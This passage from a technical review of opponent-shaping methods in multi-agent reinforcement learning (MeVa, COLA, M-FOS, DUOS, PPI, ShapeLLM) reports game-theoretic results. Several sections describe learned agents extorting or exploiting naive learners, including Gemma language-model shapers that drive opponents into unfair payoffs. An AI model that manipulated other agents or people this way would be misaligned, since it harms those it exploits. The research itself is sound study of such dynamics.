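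| Repeated game | MeVa against naive | MeVa against LOLA | MeVa against itself | LOLA against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.55 (−2.00) | −1.15 (−1.03) | −1.05 | −1.04 |
| Matching pennies | 0.24 (−0.24) | 0.30 (−0.30) | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Chicken | 0.96 (−0.98) | −0.23 (0.14) | −0.08 | −1.64 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two MeVa players cooperate almost all the time, about as well as two LOLA players. Against a naive learner, MeVa gets a higher return than it would from mutual cooperation, while the naive learner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The returns are roughly what they would be if the naive learner always cooperated and the MeVa player defected every other round. The team identifies the strategy as a form of zero-determinant extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The extortioner makes cooperation the other player's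 best reply but keeps most of the benefit.

MeVa did not extort LOLA, although the paper's text says it did to a small extent. LOLA did slightly better in the reported figures, as the table's caption states.

Extortion of this kind is impossible in a zero-sum game, so MeVa's gains in matching pennies must come from exploiting how its opponents learn. Its networks were trained against the same kind of opponent they were tested against, so these gains do not show how MeVa would do against an unfamiliar learner.

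In chicken, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, so their average return shows how often they crash. Two MeVa players crash less than once in a thousand rounds, and two LOLA players about once in sixty. But two naive learners also rarely crash, with an average return of −0.05, so avoiding crashes doesn't require foresight. MeVa's advantage is that it also exploits naive learners, while still rarely crashing against another MeVa player. It did worse than LOLA when the two played each other.

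The repeated-game experiments did not include COLA, so the Logistic game is the only direct comparison between COLA and meta-value learning. Meta-value learning's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on how the network is trained. The team normally trained one network on many values of γ at once. When they trained it on γ = 0.95 alone, the players ended in mutual defection, even though the network was meant to solve the same equation. The method is also not guaranteed to converge. It resembles independent Q-learning, in which each player separately learns the value of its own moves, and nobody has shown that this converges in general-sum games.

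### Practical limits

MeVa players must see each other's parameters while they learn. The MeVa paper argues that this is not necessarily unrealistic, because one could use MeVa to find good policies and then deploy them without further training.

Scaling is harder. If the policies are neural networks, V̂ has to take all their weights as input, and training has to store many long sequences of them. A single output helps with neither problem. The team suggests giving V̂ a description of how the policies behave instead of their weights, and leaves this to future work. It also warns that γ is hard to interpret, because its effect depends on the learning rate and on how the policies and the network represent their parameters. (MeVa's main rival in these tests, model-free opponent shaping, does not limit a player's policy changes to small gradient steps.)

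### Correct forecasts and fixed points

Like LOLA, MeVa also fails to preserve the Nash equilibria of the original game. In COLA, the term that drives consistent players away from stable fixed points comes from the mistimed derivative, but correcting the timing does not solve the problem.

Let g₂ be player 2's MeVa step. Suppose both MeVa players rest at a fixed point of the original game, so that ∇₁V₁ and ∇₁R₁ are both zero. Differentiating the equation for V₁ then leaves, for any positive γ,

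(∇₁g₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁ = 0.

This is COLA's condition with the meta-value in place of the loss. Player 1 stays only if it has nothing to gain, over the whole future, from changing player 2's next step.

In the Tandem game, player 1 can always gain by raising x from a resting point. If it raises x by one unit, both players then gradually lower their own values by half a unit. The sum x + y returns to where it was, but x ends up half a unit higher and y half a unit lower, which permanently reduces player 1's loss by 1. Player 1 predicts all this correctly. However, player 2 has the same incentive, and when both act on it, they come to rest above x + y = 1.

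The resting sum s follows from the same reasoning. Let w be the factor by which the sum's distance from rest shrinks at each update. If player 1 raises x by a small amount ε, then t updates later its loss has changed by ε[(2s − 1)wᵗ − 1]. At rest, the discounted total of these changes must be zero, which gives

s = ½ [1 + (1 − γw)/(1 − γ)].

To keep step sizes comparable across values of γ, the team multiplies the returns by 1 − γ. With that scaling, w = 1 − 4α(1 − γ)/(1 − γw²). At α = 0.1, the convergent solution with equal steps gives:

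| γ | Resting sum s | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 1.80 |
| 0.99 | 3.13 | 13.3 |

COLA's consistent pair has a summed loss of 0.40 at this α. Looking further ahead therefore makes the outcome much worse here, although it led every pair to the better solution in the Logistic game, where both players want to reach the same point. In the Tandem game each player wants the other to yield, and a patient player puts more weight on the lasting gain from making the other yield.

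An earlier version of the work, *Learning with Learning Awareness using Meta-Values*, argues that the meta-value's gradient is a more reliable direction for improvement than the original objective's gradient. In the Tandem game, this is true at most when one player's change is considered alone. When both players follow their meta-values, both end up with higher losses than naive learners starting from the same parameters.

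Leaving a fixed point can also benefit both players. In Letcher's example, the losses are xy − y and x − xy, and the origin is a stable fixed point where both losses are zero. LOLA players leave it, and for α below 1/2 both settle at negative losses. Solving the consistency equations for this game shows that the linear consistent pair also leaves the origin and both players gain at every positive α. At α = 0.1 their losses are about −0.12 and −0.08, whereas a rule that always preserved fixed points would keep both at zero.

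## Agents that learn how the other player learns

LOLA assumes a learning rule for the other player, and COLA replaces that assumption with a pair of mutually consistent rules. A player can also learn from experience how the other player changes, without assuming a rule. Meta-value learning partly does this by training its network on the other player's actual updates. Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues published a year earlier, doesn't need derivatives of the game.

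### A game whose moves are policies

As in meta-value learning, the whole training process becomes a game, but here each move is a policy for one episode of the original game. After every episode, a meta-agent looks at the policies both players just used and chooses the next policy for its own player, while the other player updates by whatever rule it has. A standard optimiser adjusts the meta-agent's weights to raise its total return over 100 episodes.

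The meta-agent learns from the returns it receives as the other player updates, without forecasting those updates. If a policy makes the other player more cooperative ten updates later, the later returns rise and training reinforces that policy. This removes LOLA's short horizon, and also its timing error, because training counts the other player's reaction only once it has happened.

Against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51, while the learner averaged −2.14, worse than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS switched between a policy that rewards cooperation and one that defects, too quickly for the learner's gradient steps to keep up. Lu and colleagues then let the opponent see M-FOS's next policy and take a thousand gradient steps to find the best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 by extorting the opponent.

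### When two meta-agents meet

Lu and colleagues call M-FOS "consistent in self-play", but they mean something weaker than COLA's condition, which requires a pair of update functions in which each player correctly forecasts the other's step. M-FOS makes no explicit forecast that could be wrong, but it also has no equation for checking whether a meta-agent's behaviour suits its opponent.

The old inconsistency reappears when two meta-agents train together. Each adjusts its weights as if the other's were fixed, so both are naive learners in the larger game. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such learning is unstable and depends heavily on the starting point. They therefore train each meta-agent against naive learners first and gradually replace those with another meta-agent. After this training, two meta-agents averaged −1.01 each in the prisoner's dilemma, mostly by playing tit-for-tat, and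 −0.01 in chicken.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, a member of the group behind M-FOS asks whether two meta-agents might sometimes settle on bad outcomes, and suggests that a "Meta-M-FOS" could exploit M-FOS agents by training against them while they learn. That would recreate the hierarchy of higher-order LOLA, with meta-agents at each level. It was also an open question whether M-FOS preserves stable fixed points. A general guarantee seems unlikely, since meta-value learning pursues a similar long-run goal and moves away from stable fixed points in the Tandem game.

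Lee and colleagues retested M-FOS in 2026, along with Shaper, a successor that merges the meta-agent and the policy into one recurrent network. They also tested a method of their own, DUOS, in which a network reads the record of play after each match and outputs changes to the agent's policy. Each learner's score against a copy of itself is on a scale from 0 for the worst tournament entrant to 1 for the best:

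| Learner | Opponents during training | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Naive learners | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| Shaper | Naive learners | 0.33 | 0 |
| M-FOS with the curriculum | Naive learners, then another M-FOS agent | 1.03 | – |
| DUOS | Copies, naive learners, fixed strategies and exploiters | 1 | 1 |

(M-FOS with the curriculum was not a tournament entrant, so it can score above 1.)

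The result in chicken closely resembles LOLA's arrogance. M-FOS and Shaper each earn about 3.9 per round against a naive learner, which swerves, but only 0.06 and 0.26 against each other. A round without a crash gives the two players at least 5 in total, so they must crash in more than 93 per cent of rounds. Neither method was designed to assume that its opponent is naive, but both learned from naive opponents and then behaved as if they were still facing one.

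The curriculum only partly fixes the problem. It produced almost full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid, only one of three runs with the original code reached Lee and colleagues' threshold.

DUOS is closer to COLA in form, since its network also outputs policy updates, but it never receives the opponent's policy or payoffs. By the end of 50 matches in the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds while DUOS did so in 16 per cent. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds, so the shaping depended on DUOS changing its policy. Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93 per cent of rounds overall. However, whenever copies met in training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of their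 two returns. This gave DUOS a direct incentive to cooperate with itself, so the result is weak evidence about purely selfish shapers.

### Adapting within an episode

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier shaping methods for "hardcoded, often inconsistent, assumptions" about how other agents learn. It also objects to dividing agents into naive learners, which update often, and meta-learners, which update slowly and watch the naive learners. In the paper's experiment, every learning agent has both roles.

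The only game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per episode. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Each learning agent is a small recurrent network that takes in the history of the episode so far. It plays half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy defined by five random cooperation probabilities, the same form of policy used in the original LOLA experiments. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it has.

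Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected. The second, predictive policy improvement (PPI), is new. A PPI agent learns a model that predicts the next action, observation and reward in an episode, including its own actions. To choose an action a after a history h, it uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the action's value Q(h, a). It then plays with probabilities

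π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) exp(βQ(h, a)),

where p(a | h) is the model's prediction of what the agent itself will do. With β = 0.01, an action worth 10 points more than the alternative has its odds raised by only about a tenth. The agent plays 20,000 episodes this way, and a fresh model trains on these and all earlier episodes. After 30 such phases, the small improvements have accumulated.

With both methods, the agents came to cooperate with each other, across ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time. Without the fixed opponents, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also defected when the fixed opponents stayed but each agent received a description of its opponent at the start of the episode. Variety alone is therefore not enough, and the agents must also have to work out whom they are facing. (For PPI, the first of these tests changed the initial training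 data as well, so it is less clean than the A2C version.)

### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result with a mechanism that Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed for agents that shape naive learners, and test its steps separately.

An agent was first trained only against random fixed opponents. It learned to identify its opponent during the episode and move towards the best reply, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. A naive learner adapts in the same way, but over many episodes.

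Other players can influence an agent that adapts to what it sees. Weis and colleagues froze the weights of one such agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by behaving so that cooperation on unfair terms seemed to be the frozen agent's best reply. With PPI, the extortioner earned about 0.9 per round, more than its victim but slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from full cooperation. With A2C, it earned about 1.25, although its irregular behaviour suggested that it was exploiting a quirk in the victim rather than using a general form of extortion.

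Finally, two extortioners played each other and continued to train. Each partly succeeded in making the other cooperate within the episode, so cooperation rose, and weight updates then reinforced the behaviour that had produced it. For PPI, this led to cooperation. The A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection.

All these steps happen at once during training in the mixed pool. The fixed opponents give every agent a continuing reason to adapt, so the agents remain open to being shaped by each other. Early in training, Weis and colleagues saw both agents try to extort at the start of an episode and cooperate more as it went on.

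The agents' weight updates are still naive. An A2C agent treats the other agents as part of its environment, although their weights are changing too. PPI likewise fits its model as if the process generating the data were fixed. Weis and colleagues found that naive updates can lead to cooperation when the policies being updated can themselves adapt, even though the learners' assumptions about each other's training are still incorrect. LOLA players also cooperate in this game despite false beliefs, so the result does not show what would happen in games where false beliefs do more harm, such as chicken.

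It is also unclear how robust the mechanism is. Lee and colleagues rebuilt the earlier method of Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, which has no public code. They reproduced its shaping of naive learners but not its result in a mixed pool, where their version scored 0.035 on a check with a pass mark of 0.5. They did not test Weis and colleagues' method. Weis and colleagues extrapolate from one matrix game and a network with 128 hidden units when they suggest that the approach will scale to large language models.

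### Agents that predict themselves

PPI is a practical approximation of a theory of ideal agents from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment and shifts its belief towards those that predict well. The agents in this theory instead have hypotheses about whole universes that include the agents themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everyone else's.

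A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 guarantees that the agents' predictions will become accurate if the true universe is on their list of hypotheses, a condition known as having a grain of truth. This holds even when the other players are learning and the environment never settles down. The total error is also bounded, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the truth seemed at the start. If an agent initially gave the true hypothesis one chance in a million, the bound is only twice as high as for one in a thousand.

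When two agents predict each other, it may be impossible for both to have a list of hypotheses that includes a correct description of the other. Agent 1's behavior depends on its hypotheses, so agent 2 needs a hypothesis that describes an agent with exactly those hypotheses. Adding it changes agent 2's behavior, and agent 1 may then have no hypothesis that fits. The agents can keep extending their lists in turn forever. Higher-order LOLA has a similar problem, because two players at the same level each model the other as one level lower, however high that level is.

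Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues avoid the regress by defining a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can reason about every computable universe and also about universes in which other agents use the same predictor. They prove that such a predictor exists.

A consistent pair of update functions ends the regress in a similar way, because it is a fixed point of the LOLA operator. In both cases the solution is defined in terms of itself, so there is no top level at which a player must model the other incorrectly. But the inductor provably exists, while some games have no consistent pair at certain look-ahead rates. COLA's condition also requires correct forecasts at every parameter pair from the start, whereas the ideal agents may forecast poorly at first and only have to become accurate about the history that actually occurs.

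This second difference affects the outcome. The ideal agents converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen if an agent took an action that nobody takes. Two agents could defect forever because each believes that cooperating would be even worse, and never find out whether that is true. Similarly, in the economists' theory of conjectures, a player could be right about a rival's actions and still have false beliefs about how the rival would react.

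Predicting oneself also makes a new kind of cooperation possible. Standard game theory recommends defecting in a single prisoner's dilemma, even when the two agents are identical. But an agent that knows it is facing its twin can treat its own choice as evidence about the twin's. Cooperating then suggests that both will cooperate, which is better for it than both defecting. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. It is controversial because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

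In the Tandem game, correct prediction alone does not determine how well the players do. A LOLA or COLA player expects that if it pushes more, the other will push less. Suppose instead that two identical players start with equal parameters, and each expects the other to make the same change as itself. Player 1's loss is (x + y)² − 2x, and with s = x + y, its slope when both parameters rise together is 4s − 2. The players therefore settle at s = 0.5, where their summed loss is lowest. The convergent consistent pair settles above s = 1, where the summed loss is higher, even though the players in both pairs predict each other correctly. This calculation is not in the paper.

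The strong results hold only for idealised agents. The universal agents start with a prior over all computable universes that favours simple ones, and no real computer can calculate such a prior exactly. For PPI agents, Weis and colleagues prove only that, under standard continuity assumptions, there is at least one state of training in which no small change to an agent's model would improve its predictions. The model can still be inaccurate in that state, and they do not prove that training will reach that state. If the predictions are perfect there, the result is a subjective embedded equilibrium, which could still be mutual defection.

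### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* extended this work to language models in October 2025 with ShapeLLM. The shaper and its opponent are both copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The opponent updates its weights after every 20-round game, while the shaper updates only once every five games. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred.

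Shaping was very effective. In the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners earned 1 each per round, the payoff for mutual defection. A shaper earned 3.96, while its opponent earned 0.10. In matching pennies, the shaper won nearly every round. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting together, but each can play safe by hunting alone. Pairs of naive learners averaged 1.30 in this game, but when one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96.

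These experiments show that language models can both shape other learners and be exploited by shapers. But every shaper faced a naive learner, so the asymmetry between shaper and learner remains, and the experiments do not show whether two shapers would cooperate. The results for M-FOS and Shaper in chicken are a reason to expect poor outcomes, because ShapeLLM adapts those methods and its shaper also learned to drive straight against an opponent that gives way.

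### COLA's condition in 2026

No paper from 2026 appears to use COLA's consistency condition or test it directly. Lee and colleagues describe it among earlier work but train DUOS on long-run returns. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a LOLA-style gradient correction, but the influence works through the players' beliefs. It computes the correction once from a batch of play and spreads it over the following updates.

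*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) builds on Advantage Alignment, which changes how an agent values its actions. If the agent's earlier actions have gone better than expected, it gives extra weight to actions that also benefit the other players, and if they have gone worse, to actions that harm those players. This produces a form of reciprocity without predicting anyone's next parameter update. Advantage Alignment also works with more than two players and when players cannot see everything, both of which would be difficult for COLA's networks.
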